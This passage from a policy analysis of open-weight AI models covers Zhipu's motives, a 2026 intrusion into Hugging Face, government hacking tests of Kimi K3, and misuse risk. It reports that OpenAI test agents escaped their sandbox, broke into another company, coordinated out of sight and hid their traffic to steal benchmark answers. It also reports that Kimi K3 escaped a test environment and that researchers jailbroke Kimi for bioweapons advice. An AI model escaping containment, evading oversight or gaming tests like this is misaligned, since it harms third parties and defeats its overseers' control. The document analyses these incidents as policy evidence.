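Tang could answer that the two outcomes aren't equally bad. An attacker who is one of 5,000 faces thousands of others with the same tools, who can defend themselves and help repair the damage. If one of only 5 organisations decides to seize power, there may be nobody left who can resist. He could add that concentrated control does harm even when nobody has bad intentions. The June order withdrew Fable from everyone, including Americans it was never meant to affect, because a few officials worried about a technique whose results, by Anthropic's account, other models could easily reproduce.

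Tang's argument is much stronger for a model that is good at coding than for one that is good at designing biological weapons. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw before attackers exploit it, so wide access provides some protection. But if 5,000 groups can make a pathogen and one releases it, the other 4,999 can't protect anyone by making it too. They would need vaccines, protective equipment and ways of detecting an outbreak, most of which they could develop without the dangerous model.

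There are also ways to limit concentrated power without publishing weights. Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Courts could review such decisions, and several governments could test the same model. A company or government that has become powerful enough may ignore these checks, but they don't give the capability to every criminal who can afford the hardware, as publishing weights does.

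### Zhipu's commercial reasons

Zhipu had little choice but to release its model weights if it wanted foreign customers. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, said in a November 2025 interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company with a closed model won't get into the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Many foreign companies don't want to send their data to a Chinese firm, but may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

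Zhipu's flagship was still closed in 2024. Li said the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's minds, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from its API and partnerships. He compared this to making a cake bigger before taking a bite. In another interview, he told the newsletter aiproem that Zhipu doesn't have a cloud business like Alibaba's or ByteDance's, so the model itself has to be the selling point.

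The strategy has worked very well. Annualised revenue from Zhipu's platform for selling access to its models had reached 1.7 billion yuan by March 2026, a sixtyfold rise in a year, according to 36氪. Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on the Monday after Anthropic's withdrawal, a day before the company published GLM-5.2's weights. On 9 July, two days before Tang's memo, the company sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares. Coming so soon after the sale, a memo about the company's great future and the importance of openness was also good publicity.

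Publishing weights may help with Zhipu's shortage of computing power. Liu and Osawa report in *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that rising demand and American export controls have made computing power a growing constraint. When a foreign cloud company hosts an open model, it supplies the chips. Amazon's cloud service began offering GLM-5.3 in the autumn and pays Zhipu based on customer usage, according to a headline from 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet.

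These motives are a good reason not to take Zhipu's word that openness is safer. Suppose a company in its position would praise openness 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 51% after hearing Zhipu make it. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's warnings about powerful models in the wrong hands, because Anthropic makes its money from closed models.

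But Zhipu's motives don't make the claim false. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 keeps working after an export ban whether Tang published it out of principle or to raise the share price. The commercial motive even supports part of the argument, since foreign customers prefer open weights because having them reduces their dependence on a Chinese supplier.

Statements that go against a company's interests are more informative. Tang defended openness while officials in Beijing were considering restrictions, which might have taken some courage, although Xi publicly endorsed open source less than a week later. Zhipu's decision to delay GLM-5.3 is more informative, because the company profits from releasing models quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu warned the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu also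 held back the weights for two weeks, so it was probably at least somewhat worried about who would download them.

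## The Hugging Face intrusion and the use of GLM-5.2 for defence

In July 2026 Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its systems, after American models had refused much of the work. Chinese state media presented the case as a success for open AI, and several prominent Americans drew similar conclusions. The case shows that open weights can help defenders, as their supporters promise, though GLM-5.2 did less than many headlines suggested.

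### The intrusion

The attack started as a test at OpenAI. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to find and exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure the limits of their ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses on its public service. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and used it to get out.

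Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to steal them. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents took credentials and reached internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem connected to hacking tests.

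METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a group of agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board, whereas early accounts mention a single agent. About 700 agents took part, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026).

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's staff didn't begin to see signs that their own agents had escaped until the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

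### What GLM-5.2 did

Many editors gave GLM-5.2 the leading role in their headlines. Shen (2026) ran under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, and TechRadar used "contained" and "stops" in different versions of the headline for *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). The trade publication SC Media used a more accurate verb, "investigate", in *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

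Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own alert system detected the attack. The system uses language models to pick out real threats from the daily noise, but the disclosure doesn't name them. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack, but nothing in the disclosure supports this.

Security staff then disabled the part of the system that the agents had exploited and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 only after that. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs while it was stopping the intrusion, which fits this order of events. OpenAI, however, credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the activity, and says that Hugging Face had begun containment and reconstruction with open-source models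 by the time the two companies spoke. Open models may therefore have helped with more than the investigation, but OpenAI doesn't credit GLM-5.2 specifically with stopping the intrusion.

Hugging Face had to investigate a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them decoys or failed attempts, and the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the encrypted material. It also helped staff put the events in order, list traces of the intrusion, and work out which credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, which matters because stolen credentials are dangerous until someone knows to cancel them.

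### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face had first tried two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. To analyse an attack, an investigator has to submit the attacker's commands and malicious code. An attacker who wants to understand or improve that code would submit the same text, and the provider's filters usually can't verify who sent it or why.

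Users who explain that their work is defensive don't get much further, because attackers in some recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report. Providers therefore tend to restrict cybersecurity requests in general. Fable 5 passes them to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block them.

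A provider that can't tell attackers from defenders has to help both or refuse both. Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a given type of request are attackers, helping an attacker does harm *H*, and helping a defender does good *B*. Answering everyone is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*. If 2% are attackers, the harm has to be less than 49 times the benefit. That seems likely for a request to sort old log entries, but much less likely for a request to write a working attack on a power station.

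On this reasoning, Anthropic's filters were probably too broad for Hugging Face's purposes. Explaining what an intruder has already done usually helps the victim more than the intruder. But defensive and malicious requests aren't always easy to tell apart, because someone who asks a model to decipher malicious code may be planning to reuse it.

### What local weights added

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, no provider could block its requests or suspend its account during the investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". A downloaded model can still refuse requests because of its built-in safeguards, but the user can change the instructions, fine-tune it or try another model.

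Hugging Face also didn't have to send the logs to an outside company. The logs referred to credentials, some of which might still have worked, so keeping the logs private would have been an advantage even if Claude had answered every question.

Cheng (2026), in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem*, quotes a good explanation from Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese government think tank. He said GLM-5.2 was useful mainly because Hugging Face could run it locally and offline, with full control of the weights and no outside review policy. Cheng's own explanation is that customisable safety settings let the model distinguish defensive from malicious requests. This is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 had no more information about the sender than Claude did. Hugging Face also didn't need the model to make this distinction, since the company knew who was using it.

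None of this depended on the model being Chinese. Any open-weight model with similar skills would have offered the same two advantages.

The benefits are harder for smaller organisations to get. Hugging Face has powerful hardware and staff who know how to run large models. A reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would be good enough for a company without them, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, an attack is a bad time to set them up for the first time. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model in advance. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, is a practical guide to doing so.

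### How people used the case

Chinese state media quickly turned the incident into an argument about national approaches to AI. Xinhua reported on 23 July that GLM-5.2 had helped resolve the crisis, according to EconoTimes. A *Global Times* article published the same day, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), quoted Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute. He said America's closed approach had "structural flaws" because filters meant to prevent misuse can shut out defenders. He argued more broadly that "openness and sharing can strengthen AI security".

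Chen Jing's point about filters is sound, but the article soon moves on to download figures, the popularity of Chinese models and American proposals to ban them. These are commercial and diplomatic matters. The incident would be just as good an example for defenders even if Chinese models had a tiny market share.

Wei Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, makes a more cautious claim in his article than in its headline, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. He writes that GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the attack, trace abnormal behaviour and support the response. He concludes that governing AI well may matter more than building the most powerful models.

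Two Chinese academics also discussed issues beyond GLM-5.2. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that China and the United States should cooperate on monitoring risks and responding to incidents. Zhang Yue of Shandong University told Cheng that the key question was whether people could still understand, test and supervise increasingly autonomous systems. That question is more about safety than security, and GLM-5.2's success at reading logs does little to answer it. Zhang nevertheless praised Chinese open-source AI for making the global ecosystem more diverse.

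In August, Sina News' *美国AI业界人士：中国开放模型更有利于维护AI安全* (2026) summarised in Chinese a South China Morning Post article about Andrew Ng, an American co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist of Baidu. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help, Ng and a colleague used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to check the security of an open-source agent they had released. He said that, from what he had seen, open-weight models seemed safer than closed ones. The headline narrows this claim to Chinese open models. The summary also includes a concession from Matt White, formerly of the Linux Foundation, that worries about open weights are real and reasonable.

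Americans also used the incident in their arguments. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is an argument for loosening the safeguards on closed models, and it would apply whether or not anyone published weights.

Delangue went further than his company, writing on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". His business depends on open models, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise this lesson. Hugging Face's disclosure describes the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is more convincing because the company had just lost time to those measures.

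### The security experts' letter

A month before the intrusion, security experts had made a similar argument about closed models. After an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking for the decision to be reversed. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported about 100 signatories within three days of the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) later reported nearly 150. The signatories included security executives, researchers and the computer scientist Paul Vixie.

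The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the government seemed most alarmed that Fable could write a proof of concept, which is code showing that someone can exploit a flaw. Attackers can use this code as a blueprint, but defenders use it to understand what they have to fix. The signatories argued, as Anthropic did later, that other models could do the same, so withdrawing Fable would do little to stop attackers.

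This marginal-risk argument is good if the signatories are right about the other models, but it doesn't cover everything Anthropic withdrew. Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks.

The letter supports the claim that defenders need capable models, but not the claim that they need the weights, because its signatories wanted the government to restore access to closed models.

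### A closed developer's failure

The intrusion is evidence that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. OpenAI kept its weights private, ran the test on its own systems and employed a large security team, yet its agents spent days inside another company's network. OpenAI also apparently took longer than the victim to recognise the agents' activity, even though critics of open weights often point out that closed developers can monitor how people use their models.

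Schneier writes that if the agents had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis." He also asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under American computer crime law. These are fair points about double standards, but they concern how governments treat developers, not whether developers should publish weights.

The incident also illustrates a risk of open weights. OpenAI's models were dangerous partly because the company had reduced their refusals and removed the filters. Anyone with the weights of an equally capable model could do the same and then deliberately aim it at a target. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers and took some care, which an extortionist probably would not. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents only simulated every destructive command they sent to cloud services.

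After the accident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had caused it and restricted researchers' access to the model. Keeping the weights private hadn't prevented the accident, but OpenAI could take the model out of use only because nobody else had a copy.

### The same tool for both sides

A model that helps defenders without verifying who they are will help attackers too. Stegmüller reports in *GLM-5.2* that the model finds security flaws about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and calls this dangerous. Delangue answers that attackers already use AI agents unconstrained by guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

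This argument is strongest when attackers already have a model as good as the one being released. If the new open model is better than what they had, publishing it strengthens both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on how well each can use it.

A simple calculation shows why this is hard to predict. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Defenders search first and repair every flaw they find, then attackers search for the rest. Each side has the same chance, *q*, of finding any particular flaw, and the searches are independent. The chance that attackers find at least one unrepaired flaw is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))¹⁰.

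| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers find an unrepaired one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Giving attackers and defenders a better tool makes attacks more likely at first. Defenders gain a clear advantage only when the tool finds nearly every flaw. If both sides use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. Large companies may well search first, but many hospitals and small firms won't search at all, and repairs can take months to reach everyone who needs them.

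Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read logs of an attack that had already happened. Improving that skill probably favours defenders, but developers can't release a model's ability to read logs without also releasing its ability to look for flaws. Success at reading logs is therefore a weak reason to expect that releasing the whole model makes people safer.

### Verified access

A closed developer can check who its users are and remove some restrictions for defenders, instead of publishing weights. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 members of its Project Glasswing programme, according to SC Media, and OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A letter of 13 May 2026 to America's National Cyber Director, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), asked for wider "controlled defensive access" to such models. After the Hugging Face incident, Shrenik Kothari,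 an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that American companies should change how they control access instead of abandoning safeguards.

Verification gives the provider information that the request lacks. In the earlier example, 2% of the people sending a request were attackers. If a check approves 80% of the defenders but only 2% of the attackers, attackers make up about 0.05% of approved users. Helping every approved user is then worthwhile unless the harm from helping an attacker is more than about 1,960 times the benefit of helping a defender. The provider can also keep records and withdraw access from anyone who abuses it.

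A fifth of the defenders in this example still get no help. They would probably include many small or foreign organisations, which may find it harder to prove who they are. Delangue's complaint about helping only "a few selected ones" is reasonable, given that one of the main programmes has about 200 members.

On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its scheme. A company that waits until a break-in to apply may also have to complete an application while responding to the attack. Defenders therefore need to arrange access beforehand, just as they need to install an open model beforehand.

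Verified access also leaves in place two of the problems that GLM-5.2 solved. Customers still have to send their logs to the provider unless it lets them run the model on their own machines. Governments can also still interrupt the service, as happened to Anthropic's vetted customers in June.

The sensible choice for many organisations is to analyse confidential records with an open model and use a verified account with a closed provider when they need a stronger one. Hugging Face ended up doing this. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to publish the weights of the most capable models, as long as the available open models are good enough to read logs.

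### Beyond one incident

The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help a real defender when hosted models refuse. Ng's experience suggests that this wasn't an isolated incident. Neither case shows how often this happens, or how often open models help attackers.

It is also unclear how much Hugging Face would have lost without GLM-5.2. The company could have tried another open model, asked OpenAI or Anthropic for special access, or had its staff do the work over several days. The benefit of GLM-5.2 was its advantage over the best of those options, which is smaller than its advantage over doing nothing.

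Counting known cases would probably make open models look better than they are. A defender who succeeds with GLM-5.2 can write about it and get praise, while an attacker has good reason to stay quiet. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had thousands of the intruder's commands and still couldn't say whether they came from a jailbroken hosted model or an open one. In the same month, the security company Sysdig reported ransomware run entirely by an AI agent, which would count against open models if the agent used open weights.

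OpenAI's statement includes a chart from Britain's AI Security Institute that compares how well open-weight and frontier models perform in long simulated attacks. The chart helps show what an attacker could do with each model, but not how much those models would help defenders stop such an attack.

A better test would be to give teams of attackers and defenders the same open model in a realistic exercise, repeat the exercise without it, and compare how often the attackers succeed and how quickly the defenders respond. Some defenders should instead get verified access to a closed model, the main alternative to publishing the weights. The exercise should also include organisations with two IT staff and no spare hardware.

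## Kimi K3 and the risk of misuse

British and American government testers have run something like the attackers' half of such an exercise on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems, and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the testers tried the model on simulated targets. It did much worse than the best American models, but its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

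### The release and its licence

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), is almost entirely about what the model can do, from designing a small chip to editing its own teaser video. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but didn't discuss misuse. The closest it came to a safety warning was listing "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation. K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, so Moonshot advised people who need it to stay within limits to spell those limits out.

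On the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot writes that it is making "frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". This is an argument about access, and none of the four safety claims accompanies it. Moonshot does report refusals, but as a handicap for competing models on its own coding test, which has 80 tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 refused three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filter caught ten, and Fable 5 refused one and handed 13 to a weaker model. Moonshot gives no such figure for K3.

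Moonshot also had a practical reason to let other companies run the model. Three days after the announcement, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because its computers could not keep up with demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell K3, under mostly commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over this threshold. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements.

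The only term in Kimi K3's licence that addresses misuse requires users to obey the law, which won't deter anyone planning a ransomware attack. Moonshot's agreements with large hosts could do more, since the company could use them to require monitoring. Zhipu went further a month later, when its licence for GLM-5.3 required the largest companies to pass a security review.

### The British and American tests

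Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it in August. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) call the results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests, all of which concerned cyberattacks.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It tests whether a model can build a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models get credit for intermediate stages, such as reproducing a crash or reading and writing memory that should be off limits. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

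The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The table gives the results. The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of newspaper coverage.

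| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the top two |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, but far behind the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI also combine results from many tests into an overall score for each model, but K3's is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than the others.

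K3's single complete attack matters more than its average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from it that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one. But one success is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because nobody defends it, noisy behaviour carries no penalty, and its builders deliberately left a route to the end.

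K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks during the evaluation. The testers had switched off the American models' service safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability. Someone without special access would have to choose between K3 and a stronger American model with its filters on, and might well find K3 more useful even though it scored less than half as high.

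Critics of open weights worry that publishing a model lets people remove its protections, but K3 had hardly any protection against use for hacking in the first place. By publishing the weights on 27 July, Moonshot instead gave up the option of adding protections later, along with the ability to watch for attackers and close their accounts.

It isn't clear why K3 trails so far at hacking when it is close to the frontier at ordinary coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on the answers of American models, and those models decline to write exploits, K3 would have had few examples to learn from. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built the model, though nowhere near all of it. If this theory is right, the filters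 on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. But it is only a guess, and Moonshot's results three months later suggest that any such effect didn't last long.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Much less evidence exists about chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 researchers, apparently from the security company Mindgard, got past Kimi's safety limits and obtained advice about biological weapons, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Skilled people can get past the refusals of most models. To judge the danger, one would need to know whether the advice was correct and whether it gave a would-be attacker anything they couldn't find in a library.

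K3's general scientific knowledge is close to the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Moonshot reports 93.5% for K3, 92.6% for Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These questions aren't about weapons, and scores this high barely distinguish the models. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that K3 is as far behind in biology as it is in hacking.

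Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of the open models that came just before K3, describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for such people. AISI's staff rarely needed to do this in their hacking tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes refused, mainly when they asked it to work out how a compiled program functions, but its refusals didn't hold. That fits DeepSeek's own finding that R1, without its filter, answered 85.9% of jailbroken questions unsafely.

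### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that helped Zhipu write its guide to managing open-weight risk, tracks the same dangers across many models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It measured the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

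In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitor showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor at the World AI Conference on 19 July, between K3's announcement and the release of its weights. On 12 August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

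Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, if dangerous abilities grow faster than the safeguards. But a severalfold rise in an index doesn't mean an attack has become several times as likely, and some of the rise may come from the new version's methods. Crossing a threshold matters more for open models because their developers can't add a new filter afterwards.

Concordia has worked with both Zhipu and DeepSeek, so it has no obvious interest in making Chinese models look dangerous, though as a safety organisation it has some interest in emphasising the dangers of AI in general. Its warning is better evidence of the direction of the risk than of its size.

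### Misuse outside the laboratory

The best-documented attack using a Chinese open model involved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government bodies. Once on a victim's computer, the malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for surveying the machine and collecting documents. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

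LAMEHUG is strong evidence that attackers use Chinese open models, but weak evidence of marginal risk, because any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. The hackers also didn't need to run Qwen themselves, because the malware reached it through Hugging Face's hosted service. A company could therefore have noticed the requests and blocked them.

Evidence of serious harm is stronger for open image generators, but it has little bearing on language models. The ransomware that Sysdig described would also be strong evidence if it turned out to have run on open weights.

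Tests are weaker evidence than any real attack, however alarming their results. CAICT found that non-experts could get working attack code from Chinese coding models in about a third of attempts. This shows that such misuse was possible and fairly easy, but not how many people have done it. Nobody keeps records of what happens on downloaded copies, so the short list of known cases is not very reassuring.

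K3's best-known incident was an accident. In August it exploited a misconfiguration to escape a British test environment and reached parts of the internet that the testers had meant to block. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no resulting harm. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 was looking for a benchmark's answers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face for the same reason a month earlier. The escape fits the "excessive proactiveness" that Moonshot had warned of. Everyone who runs a copy of K3 has to contain it without Moonshot's help.

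### Who can run Kimi K3

Supporters of the release can reply that almost nobody has the hardware to misuse such a large model. At 4 bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A common type of accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 18 of them. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which takes 20 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

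Besides the memory for its weights, K3 needs working memory for the text it is processing, which can run to a million tokens. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all of them have to be accessible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators.

Few criminals own 64 accelerators, but they can rent them. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour each, 20 accelerators would cost $60 an hour, and 64 would cost $192 an hour, or about $32,000 a week. That would deter a teenager but not a successful ransomware gang or a government.

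Paying another company to run K3 is far cheaper. Willison counted seven providers offering it on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. The testers allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. Not counting output, that much input would cost $300, or about $57 if 90% of it qualified for Moonshot's discount on repeated text. AISI put the cost of a similar attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though neither model gets as far as K3.

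Hosts can monitor their customers. Databricks, which offers Kimi models, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access immediately. But a customer banned by one host can try another, and a host that runs K3 as published serves a model that attempts cyberattacks on request.

The ways of running K3 differ in how much they cost and in who can interfere:

| Way of running K3 | What the user needs | Who can cut the user off |
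|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | An account | Moonshot |
| Another company's service | An account | That company |
| Rented accelerators | Perhaps $60 to $192 an hour, and expertise | The cloud company, which usually sees less of what the user is doing |
| Own accelerators | At least 20, preferably 64 or more, and expertise | Nobody |

A supplier that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital. If hardly anyone can afford to run K3 on their own hardware, hardly anyone can misuse it unobserved, but hardly anyone is independent of a supplier either. Tang Jie's argument that openness keeps power out of a few hands requires many people to be able to run the model themselves, while the argument that hardware requirements limit misuse requires that almost nobody can. A company therefore can't rely fully on both arguments for the same model. Competing hosts give honest users a partial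 way out, since they can switch if one supplier drops them or raises its prices, but banned attackers can switch too.

Smaller models weaken the hardware argument further. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, as DeepSeek did when it released R1. The small model is much less capable than the large one, but some attacks require very little capability. The version of Qwen behind LAMEHUG has 32 billion weights, about 1% of K3's total. At 4 bits each, they take up 16 gigabytes, so they fit on one good graphics card.

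Progress also makes any given ability easier to obtain. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in a test Moonshot uses to measure how well models exploit software flaws. By October, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, judging by its name a lighter and faster model, had solved 85.7% of them by Moonshot's count. Someone who couldn't afford to run K3 in July may have had to wait only three months for a cheaper model that was better at hacking.

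### The six-month lag

Another defence of Chinese releases is that they trail the American frontier by about half a year, so any new danger should appear in closed models first. Lawfare says K3 is roughly six months behind and attributes this to the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which gives scores but no figure in months.

AISI did estimate the lag for earlier open models. It used 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, at levels from technical novice to expert. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

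The delay is valuable because, while only closed models have a new ability, their developers can limit who uses it, governments can study it, and defenders with access can repair the flaws it exposes. AISI calls this preparation time.

How much safety a lag provides depends on how fast people prepare. If people repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every three months, 40% are still vulnerable after four months, 25% after six and 10% after ten. Cutting the lag from ten months to four would leave four times as many for attackers with an open model to find. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's results as a sign that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and openly available models is closing.

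The argument also assumes that people will notice the danger in closed models. Developers of closed models try to prevent misuse, and if they succeed, there will be no attacks to learn from. The warning then has to come from tests, and the people who get to prepare are mostly those with early access. A small hospital without access to Mythos may first encounter such abilities when it is attacked by a criminal who has downloaded a model that has them.

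Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software but much too short to prepare for many biological threats. AISI measured the lag only for cyberattacks and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the six-month figure can't be assumed to apply to biology.

The argument that Chinese models are safer to release because they lag behind American ones is awkward for Chinese companies to make. It holds only as long as American companies stay ahead and keep their best models closed, and every Chinese developer is trying to overtake them. If Zhipu or Moonshot succeeds, new dangers will appear in its own models first. The lag is a good reason to worry less about K3 in particular, but as a policy it relies on other companies holding back first.

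### Moonshot's October curbs

In late October, three months after K3, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day.

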